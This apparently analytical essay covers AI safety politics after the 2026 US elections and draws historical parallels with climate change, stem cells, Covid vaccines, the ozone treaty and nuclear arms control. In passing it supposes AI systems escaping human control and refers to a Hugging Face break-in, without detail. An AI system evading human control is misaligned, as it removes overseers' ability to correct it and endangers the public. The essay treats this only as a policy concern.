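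When conservatives in the groups found the Hugging Face story alarming in August, Trump had also not yet called the risk a hoax, and no one has repeated the test since. The September campaign for action relied heavily on warnings from Amodei and other insiders, an argument close to the one that had failed with conservatives in July.

A former congressman running again in southern Virginia reached a similar view about where to begin. He wrote in The New Republic that he had planned to talk about the cost of living and avoid AI for his first few months, but voters asked about AI at every event in his first week. Most asked about children, scams and work, though a 73-year-old watermelon grower told him that "rogue bots" might kill everyone. He thinks safety advocates have made a broad coalition harder to build by talking about extinction and neglecting the harms people already know.

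### What the new Congress can pass

By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The table shows how many Republicans they would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 250 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
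| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 250 | Up to 40 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Persuading four Republican senators seems possible, given what Hawley, Kennedy and Cruz have said and proposed. But Susan Collins, who co-sponsored the amendment that removed the ban on state AI laws, lost her seat, and Thom Tillis is retiring. Democrats may not all vote together. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 to support Jimmy Panetta of California, who wants any federal law to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness".

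Overriding a Trump veto would be much harder. It could take the votes of as many as 51 Republicans across the two houses, and in September only just over a dozen were willing to tell reporters that the risk was real.

Wiblin suggests several ways to make progress despite the veto. Congress could pass measures that both parties already like, such as tighter chip export controls and stronger protection for the files that contain a company's AI model. It could put money for the government's AI testing centre into the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. The Senate could reject nominees whose views on AI it dislikes. Democratic committee chairs can now subpoena companies to answer questions under oath without Republican votes, and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has promised a large number of subpoenas.

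Hearings could reveal a lot about what the laboratories know, but they cannot make a company stop training a model. Wiblin thinks these measures will not be enough. He wants Congress to slow the race while AI systems are near human level, and he guesses that it will take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in to change Trump's mind or produce the votes to override him.

### Both parties or one?

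Public First's supporters can point out that no bill can pass the Senate without Republicans. Leading the Future now makes the same argument. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that anyone serious about regulation should build "a broad coalition for action". He is right about the votes, though his group also benefits if safety advocates have to accept whatever the most reluctant Republicans will support.

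The argument for relying on Democrats is strong in the House, because a representative's first vote in a new Congress is for Speaker, and the Speaker largely decides which bills reach the floor. If Singer had won in Florida, he might have supported every safety bill, but he would also have helped keep Mike Johnson as Speaker, and Johnson wanted the companies to regulate themselves. The Republicans Public First backed in swing districts could therefore have hurt its cause more than they helped it.

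This objection is much weaker in safe Republican seats, where a Republican will win anyway and the primary decides which one. Doug Fiefia won his primary for the Utah Senate after writing a safety bill that the White House had opposed. Money spent on candidates like him can change what Republicans think without changing which party is in control. In the US Senate, where Democrats are four votes short, Ricketts could also be more useful to Public First than the four House Republicans who lost, if he votes for the rules it wants.

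The campaign to make AI industry money a political liability works by frightening politicians who already hold office. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's spending. But Republicans who see nine of their colleagues on a list of defeated targets may conclude that AI safety is a tool for Democrats to use against them. Ma and Miles's experiments suggest that Republican voters would then like AI safety less.

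Some conservatives drew a different lesson from the defeat. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies blamed Republicans who had ignored voters' concerns and sided with "Big Tech and corporate plutocrats". Byron Donalds, the Republican governor-elect of Florida, seems to have seen the danger earlier. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for him, but he backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

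## How did climate change, stem cells and Covid vaccines become partisan?

After the 2026 elections, neither party had a settled position on the risk of losing control of AI. Climate change was at a similar stage in the late 1980s, and about twenty years later it was one of the widest party divides in American politics. Republicans disagreed among themselves about embryonic stem cell research before the dispute faded. Many Republicans refused Covid vaccines even though their own president had funded the vaccines' development.

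### Climate change before and after Kyoto

Congress used to pass environmental laws by huge margins. Nobody in the Senate and only one member of the House voted against the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 (Guber 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*). When Congress strengthened the law in 1990, Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky voted for it and explained, "I chose cleaner air." Jim Inhofe, then an Oklahoma congressman, co-sponsored the House bill. In 2015, Inhofe threw a snowball on the Senate floor to mock the idea of global warming.

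The early agreement was never very deep. The sociologist Riley Dunlap warned in 1974 that business would resist environmental protection once it had to bear the costs. Two years later he and a colleague found that House Democrats already voted for such protection more often than Republicans did, even after allowing for differences between their districts.

Climate change reached national politics in 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president that year, promised to use the power of the White House against the greenhouse effect. His negotiators later kept binding targets out of the United Nations climate treaty, which he signed in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. The Senate approved it without a recorded vote.

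The dispute grew once governments tried to make the targets binding. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on binding cuts for rich countries only. Vice President Al Gore flew there to support the talks, and the Clinton administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate. Coal, oil and car companies fought it, as did the coal miners' union, which is one reason Democrats from coal states also opposed it.

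Senators of both parties had objected to the cost and the exemption for developing countries. Conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh went further and attacked the evidence for warming. In Gallup's view, their campaign, aimed especially at Gore, helped make Republican leaders sceptical.

Some Republicans still wanted a climate law. In 2003 John McCain of Arizona and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a bill to hold greenhouse gas emissions at their 2000 level from 2010 and let companies trade permits to pollute. The Senate rejected it 55 to 43, with six Republicans in favour and ten Democrats against, and rejected a later version 60 to 38 in 2005. When McCain ran for president against Barack Obama in 2008, the two held nearly identical positions on climate, according to The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016). Judging by the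 Senate votes, most Republican politicians at the time probably did not share McCain's support for climate policy, although the article claims that they did.

After Obama won, the House passed a bill to cap emissions 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, but the Senate never voted on it. By the 2010 elections, doubt about climate change had become a test for Republican candidates. Guber reports that when Mitt Romney accepted the basic science during his 2012 presidential campaign, he was told this was "political suicide".

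### What the polls recorded

Voters divided by party later than politicians did. Gallup asked Americans every March whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The table shows the share who said yes in selected years, as reported in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011).

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points, before rounding) |
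|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2009 | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |

The partisan gap in belief about climate change grew in two stages. Between 2001 and 2007, Democrats became more convinced while Republicans hardly changed. From 2007 to 2010, Republican belief fell by 17 points and Democratic belief ended at its 2007 level. Belief among all Americans fell only from 54% in 2001 to 50% in 2010, so most of the change was partisan sorting.

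In 2000, Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to worry "a great deal" about global warming. By 2017 the gap had grown to 48 points, with 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans worrying that much (Norman, *Democrats Drive Rise in Concern About Global Warming*, 2017). The share of Republicans who accepted that people were causing the warming fell from 53% in 2001 to 35% in 2015, then rose to 43% in 2016 (Pacific Standard, *Climate Change Is Becoming a More Polarizing Topic*, 2016).

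### Did industry or Al Gore turn Republicans against climate science?

McCright and Dunlap blame an organised counter-movement. In their account, conservative foundations, think tanks and politicians saw the Rio treaty as a threat to free markets and set out to discredit the science behind it. Oil and coal companies helped pay for this work. The movement promoted a few dissenting scientists, most of whom benefited from ties to the fossil fuel industry and conservative think tanks (McCright 2009, *Social Bases of Climate Change*). Reporters who felt obliged to present two sides gave these scientists more attention than their standing in the field justified. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders promoted the same dissenters there.

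To measure the effect on the public, McCright and Dunlap combined ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010, each with at least 1,000 adults. They found that party made more difference to people's answers over time, after allowing for education, age, sex, race, income, churchgoing and sympathy with the environmental movement. This was true for all four of their questions: whether warming had begun, whether people were causing it, how much respondents worried about it, and whether it would threaten their way of life.

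They also found that the parties were further apart among people who knew more about the issue, or believed they did. Among Democrats who said they understood global warming very well, 79% thought it had begun, compared with 62% of other Democrats. Among Republicans, the figures were 37% and 44%. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when party leaders disagree.

These results show that the public split, but they are weak evidence about who caused the split, because none of the statistical models includes a measure of what the think tanks or oil companies did. The argument that those groups caused it rests on historical research into their spending and publications, which is better evidence of what they tried to do than of whether it worked.

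Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue instead that Republicans came to doubt climate science in reaction to Democrats. They used nearly 200 polls to estimate doubt about climate science in each quarter from 2001 to 2014, and in each year back to 1986. They used software to measure how often news stories carried messages from each party's leaders. Doubt among Republicans rose and fell with these messages, and messages from Democrats mattered most.

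They also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science expressed more doubt about it.

In the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, Merkley and Stecula report that people and groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than a quarter of news articles on climate change published between 1984 and 2014. Democratic leaders sometimes appeared in more than half, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. The Republican position was less clear. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. In 2007, the year after Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, Gore appeared in more than half of Fox News Channel's stories about climate change.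 Republicans who watched the news would therefore have learned quickly that Gore cared about climate change, but they would have learned much less about what their own party thought.

The experiment is good evidence that a Democratic endorsement can put Republicans off, but weaker evidence about what happened over twenty years, since the effect on a paid volunteer may fade within days. The polls and news stories cover that period, but Democrats talk most about climate when a law or treaty is under discussion, which is also when industry and Republican leaders campaign hardest against it. This makes the two influences difficult to separate.

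A count of news stories also doesn't measure how persuasive each appearance was. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* on the essay includes the objection that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who talks about uncertainties. And a count of newspapers and television would miss talk radio, where Limbaugh had millions of listeners.

The yearly Gallup figures fit neither explanation perfectly. Republicans' belief rose from 41% in 2005 to 45% in 2006 and 46% in 2007, but it should have fallen in those last two years, when Gore was highly visible, if he alone had repelled Republicans. The samples of Republicans were small, so the rise may be chance, but a large fall would have shown up. If the counter-movement had persuaded the Republican public directly, much of the decline in belief should have come soon after Kyoto, when the movement's members were most prominent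 in the news.

The large fall came after Obama's election, when Democrats were trying to pass a law and Republican leaders were becoming more hostile. By Obama's second term, over 40% of Republican messages opposed climate science or action. The recession probably contributed too, because people worry less about the environment when they fear for their jobs. Both explanations can be partly right. Merkley and Stecula accept that the counter-movement may have influenced Republican politicians, who could then have passed its doubts on to voters already suspicious of Gore's cause.

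Neither a campaign against climate science nor dislike of Gore can explain the whole divide. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar party patterns on other environmental problems. In a 2015 poll that Guber cites, people on the left were also more worried about climate change than people on the right in Australia, Canada, Germany and Britain. Most proposed remedies involve taxes, regulation or international treaties, which conservatives in all these countries have reasons to dislike.

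Some disputes about science don't depend on party leaders in this way. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who took in more political news doubted climate change more, but that news exposure made no difference to whether they doubted evolution. A churchgoer can learn to reject evolution from a pastor or parent without hearing a politician mention it. The argument over stem cells also began with religious beliefs that people already held.

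### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin isolated stem cells from human embryos. These cells can develop into almost any tissue, and researchers hoped to use them to treat diabetes, Parkinson's disease and spinal injuries. But extracting them destroyed embryos about five days old, mostly left over from fertility treatment. Neither party had a settled policy on the cells, though since 1996 Congress had banned federal spending on research that destroys embryos.

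Patient groups, universities and biotechnology companies wanted federal money for embryonic stem cell research. The Catholic bishops and most anti-abortion groups, who were important Republican allies, regarded it as killing. On 9 August 2001 George W. Bush announced a compromise under which the government would pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not on any created later.

Bush's stem cell policy divided Republicans who agreed about abortion. Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, a longtime opponent of abortion, argued that life begins in the womb, not in a laboratory dish. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, campaigned for stem cell research. Bill Frist, the Republican Senate leader and a heart surgeon, broke with Bush in 2005. Democrats were much more united and used the issue in their 2004 and 2006 campaigns.

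| Vote to fund research on newer cell lines | Result | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|
| House, May 2005 | 238 to 194 | 50 |
| Senate, July 2006 | 63 to 37 | 19 |
| Senate, April 2007 | 63 to 34 | 17 |
| House, June 2007 | 247 to 176 | 37 |

Bush vetoed the first bill on 19 July 2006, the first veto of his presidency, and the House fell 51 votes short of the two-thirds it needed to override him. He vetoed the second bill in June 2007. Counting three absent Democrats, supporters had 66 votes in the Senate, one short of the 67 needed to override him, but they were much further short in the House.

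Public opinion moved against Bush while he held his position. In Gallup's yearly poll on moral issues, 52% of Americans called research on embryonic stem cells morally acceptable in 2002 and 64% did in 2007. National totals can hide a growing split between the parties, but the votes in Congress give little sign that Republicans were uniting against the research. About a third of Republican senators supported it both times, despite a presidential veto in between. The fall in the number of House Republicans supporting it, from 50 to 37, partly reflects the 2006 election, in which several moderate Republicans lost their seats.

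In November 2007, Shinya Yamanaka's team in Kyoto and Thomson's in Wisconsin reported turning ordinary human skin cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. Researchers could now do much of the same work without destroying an embryo. When Obama lifted Bush's restrictions in 2009, conservatives objected and some researchers sued, but the issue never regained its earlier prominence in national campaigns.

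Nobody had settled the moral question. Some scientists still use embryonic cells, and Congress has kept its ban on funding research that destroys embryos. But each side could now get much of what it wanted without defeating the other. A reliable way to check an AI system's goals might make that possible in AI safety too, at least for people who worry about losing control of AI.

### Covid vaccines

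Before 2020, most children of Republican and Democratic parents had their routine vaccinations, and neither party campaigned against childhood vaccination. Republicans were a little more hesitant about a Covid vaccine from the start. In a Pew Research Center survey in May 2020, before a vaccine existed, 79% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said they would probably or definitely get one.

That month Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, which spent billions of dollars developing vaccines and buying doses in advance. It succeeded faster than most experts had expected, and regulators authorised the first two vaccines in December. Trump had good reason to want credit for the vaccines, and his supporters had a partisan reason to be proud of them.

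At first, distrust of Trump also put Democrats off Covid vaccines. In the autumn of 2020 Kamala Harris said she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it, but not on Trump's word alone. By September only 58% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans told Pew they would get one, down 21 points in each party. By February 2021, with Joe Biden in the White House, 83% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans had received a dose or planned to. The gap had nearly doubled to 27 points, mainly because Democrats changed their minds faster. In August 2021, 86% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans said they had had at least one dose.

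The best-known political fight, over Biden's vaccine mandate, came after most of this had happened, so it cannot have caused the gap that was already there in February. In September 2021 Biden announced that companies with at least 100 employees would have to require their workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests. The mandate gave Republicans a strong argument about personal freedom, and employers a costly rule to enforce. Republican governors and business groups sued, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule in January 2022.

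Trump kept recommending the vaccines, but millions of people who had voted for him twice refused to get one. He told Fox News in March 2021 that the vaccines were safe and that he would advise his voters to get one. When he repeated the advice at a rally in Alabama that August, some of the crowd booed. Audience members booed him again in December after he said he had had a booster.

This is important evidence against the idea that supporters simply adopt their leader's position, though Trump was not a consistent messenger. He had spent much of 2020 playing down the virus, and someone who believed him then had less reason to want protection from it. He got his own first dose in private and opposed mandates. Many conservative broadcasters encouraged doubts about the vaccines. Trump's recommendation also had some effect. In a 2021 experiment by Sophia Pink and colleagues, unvaccinated Republicans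 who saw Republican leaders, including Trump, endorse the vaccines were about 6% more willing to get one than a comparison group.

Supporters seem less likely to follow a leader's cue when it contradicts what they have already concluded, especially if other people they trust keep telling them they were right. Trump eventually moved towards his supporters' position. In 2025 he appointed Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, as health secretary. That August Kennedy's department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects using mRNA, the technology behind the first two Covid vaccines.

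Many Republicans refused the vaccines because they distrusted drug companies, federal officials and experts. Populist conservatives similarly distrust AI companies, so some may ignore Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax. They might also ignore him if he changed his mind and told them to trust government scientists who test AI systems.

### Three conditions, and whether AI meets them

Three conditions recur in these disputes. One party's leaders become closely associated with the issue, the proposed remedy threatens the other party's allies, and people's positions come to signal their identity.

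| Condition | Climate, by 2010 | Stem cells, by 2007 | Covid vaccines, late 2021 | AI safety, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One party's leaders own the issue | Yes: Gore, then Obama | Partly: Democrats led, but Hatch and Frist joined them | Yes: Biden | Partly |
| The remedy threatens the other party's allies | Yes: fossil fuel companies | Yes: religious conservatives | Yes, once Biden proposed mandates | Yes for the tech right, no for the populist right |
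| The issue is a badge of identity | Yes | No | Yes | Not yet |

The conditions describe a pattern more than a proven cause. All three disputes became partisan to some degree, so we cannot tell from them how often an issue meets the same conditions but stays out of party politics. The partisan gap over vaccines also opened before Biden's mandate threatened anyone. Calling something a badge of identity is close to calling it partisan, unless one looks for separate signs, such as whether politicians are punished for disagreeing with their party.

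AI safety is partly a Democratic issue. Democratic leaders have called for urgent action, and Trump has blamed Democrats for the fear of AI. But Republicans such as Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Ted Cruz have publicly taken the risk seriously, and few people in an autumn AP-NORC poll said either party had an advantage on AI. Many of the best-known warnings have come from company executives and scientists rather than politicians. No politician is as closely identified with AI safety as Gore was with climate change.

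That could change quickly in January 2027, when Democrats take over the committees in both houses. Democratic chairs will call the hearings, and news reports will quote them more often. If Merkley and Stecula are right, it will matter a great deal whether those reports also quote Republicans who share the concern.

Some investors and executives who back Trump stand to lose from licences, pauses or limits on what AI companies may build. But some of them also donate to Democrats, and populist Republicans want the government to restrain the companies. The industry's losses would also depend on the measure, since an audit would cost it far less than a ban on superintelligence.

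The history of climate policy gives some reason to doubt that these divisions within the parties will last. In 1997 coal had powerful Democratic defenders, including Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who wrote the Senate's resolution with Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. West Virginia now has two Republican senators. As the coal states changed parties, the economic dispute over climate came to match the partisan one more closely. Something similar could happen with AI if technology donors gave up on the Democrats or populists lost influence among Republicans.

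Most voters do not yet treat AI safety as part of their political identity. In Pew's 2026 survey, Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap on global warming in 2001 was larger, at 11 points, although the questions differ. But the widening gap between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans on AI may be an early sign of the pattern McCright and Dunlap found on climate.

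Republican politicians have also been freer to disagree on AI than they later were on climate. In 2010 Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who wanted a carbon tax, got 29% of the vote in his Republican primary runoff. He had angered conservatives on other issues too, but other Republicans treated his defeat as a warning. Doug Fiefia, by contrast, easily won his Utah primary in 2026 after the White House opposed his AI safety bill.

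## Why did ozone, arms control and online safety draw support from both parties?

In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's negotiators agreed to a treaty to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. This was nine months before James Hansen told senators that global warming had begun. No senator voted against the treaty. That December, Reagan signed a treaty with the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles, and only five senators opposed it. Democrats and Republicans have also agreed for years that large technology companies need more rules, but Congress has passed few.

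### The ozone treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, drifted upwards and released chlorine. A single chlorine atom could destroy large numbers of ozone molecules.

The chemical company DuPont had more than half of America's capacity to make CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but then spent a decade arguing that the science was too uncertain. DuPont later explained that it had thought it could wait because the theory predicted only a gradual loss of ozone. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In the early 1980s, new scientific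 reports lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a much larger loss than anyone had predicted. Researchers still disagreed about its cause, but the hole got far more public attention than gradual ozone loss ever had. In 1986 DuPont's own scientists found that growing CFC production would destroy a significant amount of ozone under almost every scenario they tested, and that September the company announced its support for international limits.

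DuPont also expected to profit from limits. The main CFCs earned little, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them. Refrigerator makers could absorb the increase because CFCs were a small part of their costs. But nobody would buy the expensive chemical while the cheap one was legal, so DuPont needed governments to create the market. Without a treaty, it expected strict rules in the United States, while a treaty would bind its European competitors too.

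CFC substitutes were not ready. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that the companies expected safety tests to take at least five years. Historians disagree about how far DuPont had changed its position. Smith (1998) says it lobbied for a stronger treaty from 1986, while a hostile case study, *Du Pont*, quotes it telling Congress in 1987 that no immediate crisis "demands unilateral regulation". Both accounts can be right, since a company may support international rules while opposing rules that apply only to American firms.

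Reagan's cabinet was more divided than the Senate later was. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to halve CFC production. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments questioned the science and opposed the second stage of cuts. One White House aide warned that the administration could end up "allied with Germany's Green Party!"

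Declassified papers from the National Security Archive (2024) show that an economic analysis weakened Hodel's side. In May 1987 Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had started out sceptical, estimated that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, and that a further 30% cut would prevent another 78,700. It put the benefits of the first step at about 100 times the cost. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers, but by 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The Archive also credits Secretary of State George Shultz, who pressed for a decision behind the scenes. The White House deliberately did not publicise the decision, which gave Republican voters little reason to take sides.

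The Montreal Protocol froze CFC production and then required cuts of 20% by 1994 and another 30% by 1999. In March 1988 the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*. Later that month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 2022 the Senate approved an amendment to the treaty 69 to 27, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, so support was no longer unanimous but still included some Republicans.

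AI safety has no equivalent of the ozone hole. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was visible, but no instrument measures how close AI systems are to escaping control, and economists cannot estimate with much confidence how many deaths a safety law would prevent.

More capable AI models also have no substitute. A refrigerator with a new gas keeps food just as cold, but a company that has to stop building more capable models has nothing equivalent to sell. However, a company that found a reliable way to check an AI system's goals would have the same reasons DuPont had to want a law requiring it. Critics would call this regulatory capture, and they could say the same of DuPont, but the treaty it supported worked, and scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover within decades.

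### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups were already asking the United States to stop alone. Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a freeze if it applied to both countries. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how the organisers sought support from the political mainstream, including by choosing St. Louis over the East Coast for their headquarters.

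Nearly a million people rallied for a nuclear freeze in New York in June 1982. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states and won in nine. Nuclear Watch New Mexico counts about 18 million voters, 60% of them in favour. They were voting on the danger itself, unlike the voters who restricted data centres in 2026.

Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would leave the Soviet Union with an advantage. In November 1982 he claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start the freeze campaign. The Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. The White House also tried to divide the campaign's supporters, using abortion and school prayer to separate conservative Christians from the secular activists who ran the movement (Peterson 2011, *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*). An AI safety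 campaign that relies on both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders is vulnerable to the same tactic.

In Congress, both the nuclear freeze and its main rival had sponsors from both parties. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, proposed an immediate freeze. Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, wanted to go ahead with new missiles in Europe before a freeze. Their plan had 61 Senate sponsors, according to TIME's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*.

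On 4 May 1983 the House passed a nuclear freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. Democrats had fewer than 270 seats, so some Republicans must have voted for it. But in the Illinois delegation, only one member broke with his party, according to Illinois Issues (1983). The House had also weakened the resolution. The weakened text let the United States keep modernising its weapons until it and the Soviet Union had ratified an agreement. That October the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set a freeze aside. In polls that year, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it, but the proposal could not get past a president who opposed it and his party's Senate majority.

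### Did protest or Soviet change produce the missile treaty?

Wittner argues that the freeze campaign eventually won because public pressure changed Reagan. In April 1982, soon after the freeze reached Congress, Reagan began saying that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In late 1983 he told Shultz that perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. Reagan's national security adviser later said the White House had seen the campaign as a serious threat to his re-election.

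Peterson thinks Wittner gives the campaign too much credit. In 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group that favoured abolishing atomic weapons, so the idea was not new to him. The movement had also lost much of its strength before the 1984 election, three years before he signed the treaty. In 1981, before the American campaign reached its peak, Reagan proposed that both countries give up their intermediate-range missiles. His proposal was much closer to the final treaty than a freeze, which would have left the existing missiles in place.

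Soviet concessions better explain the timing. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also cover missile defence and long-range weapons. He then agreed to destroy a new Soviet missile and accepted very intrusive inspections, to the Americans' surprise. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

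Protest may have influenced Soviet leaders more than American ones. Gorbachev said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements, and his foreign minister argued for the February concession as a way to win back European public opinion after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests. Public pressure probably changed how Reagan talked and made him more eager to negotiate, but he could not have reached this treaty without a change of Soviet leader.

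The Senate approved the INF Treaty 93 to 5 on 27 May 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves INF Treaty, 93-5*. Four of the five opponents were Republicans. It was hard for conservatives to accuse Reagan of being soft on the Soviet Union because he had spent years calling it a mortal enemy.

### What an AI treaty would have to verify

An agreement with China to slow the AI race would face the same two obstacles, a reluctant president and a rival government that has to agree. Trump has rejected proposals for such an agreement as a globalist scheme. Reagan attacked the nuclear freeze almost as fiercely and signed a missile treaty five years later, so Trump's hostility doesn't rule out an agreement. But an American protest movement can do little to change the Chinese government's position, particularly since that government doesn't let its own citizens organise a similar movement.

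Missiles were also easier to inspect than AI would be. A former American official told ADST, a diplomatic history archive, that inspectors visited the Soviet bases and continuously monitored the factory at Votkinsk where the missiles had been made. The treaty banned the whole class of weapons, so finding even one hidden missile would have proved cheating.

Large data centres are easy to find because they need so much power, and inspectors could count the chips inside. But the same chips can run a permitted program or a banned one, and someone can copy a finished model in minutes. Inspectors who examined the software closely enough to tell whether it was permitted might also steal it. A limit on chips or on the size of training runs would therefore be easier to verify than a promise to build only AI that people can control. Even that limit would become less useful as developers learned to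 train equally capable systems with less computing power.

### Agreement that produced little law

In 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills aimed mainly at the largest technology companies, with some Republican support. Early in 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved two more. It voted 16 to 6 for a bill that would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, and 20 to 2 for a bill that would have let people install apps without using Apple's or Google's store.

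Neither bill reached a full Senate vote. The companies spent heavily on advertising against them, and several California Democrats defended local employers, as they later did over SB 1047. Some Democratic senators also feared that the first bill would make it harder for platforms to remove hate speech, and some Republicans liked it partly for that reason. In December 2022 Congress passed only smaller measures, such as higher fees for reviewing large mergers.

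The main bills have not become law, and the dispute has mostly moved to the courts. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in 2025 he declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. In November 2025 another judge ruled for Meta in the government's case against it.

The Kids Online Safety Act came closer to passing. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote it to impose on platforms a duty of care to protect minors from harms such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House Republican leaders, some of whom worried about censorship, never brought it to a vote.

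On 29 June 2026 the House passed a version of the bill for the first time, by 267 votes to 117. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, explains that this version replaced the duty of care with a requirement for reasonable policies on a shorter list of harms that left out several related to mental health. Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate", according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved the stronger version in August, when it had 75 co-sponsors.

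On 30 September, Rand Paul blocked Blumenthal's attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote. Senate leaders could still have given the bill several days of floor time, and its 75 co-sponsors were more than enough to overcome a filibuster. If the Senate had passed it, the two houses would then have had to settle their dispute over the duty of care.

Engadget's *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee* reports that OpenAI, Apple, Microsoft, X and Snap have backed the bill, while the trade group NetChoice opposes it. Civil liberties groups worry that it would lead to age checks and censorship. People who agree that children need protection can also disagree about whom to trust with the power to protect them. Fight for the Future, one of the civil liberties groups, warns that Trump's regulators could use the bill's duty of care against LGBTQ teenagers.

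The bill's popularity has also made it useful for bargaining. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House was negotiating in June 2026 to pass the bill in return for blocking state AI laws. The deal would give Blackburn much of what she wanted when she helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. But on 3 November, 45 state and territorial attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in support of the Senate's version, partly because it lets states pass stronger protections, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*. States had already got further than Congress in one case, when Meta agreed in August to pay them up to about $17 billion and to restrict how minors use Facebook and Instagram, though a court still had to approve the settlement.

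### Two laws that did pass

Congress did act against TikTok. Many members feared that its Chinese owner, ByteDance, would give Americans' data to Beijing or spread propaganda. In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 to ban the app unless ByteDance sold it. A revised bill became law that April, with a deadline of 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January.

Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but he now wanted to save it. On his first day back in office, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he kept extending the delay. In January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. The law helped force a change of ownership, but a year late and on terms Trump had approved. A law that let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous AI model would also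 depend on the president's willingness to enforce it.

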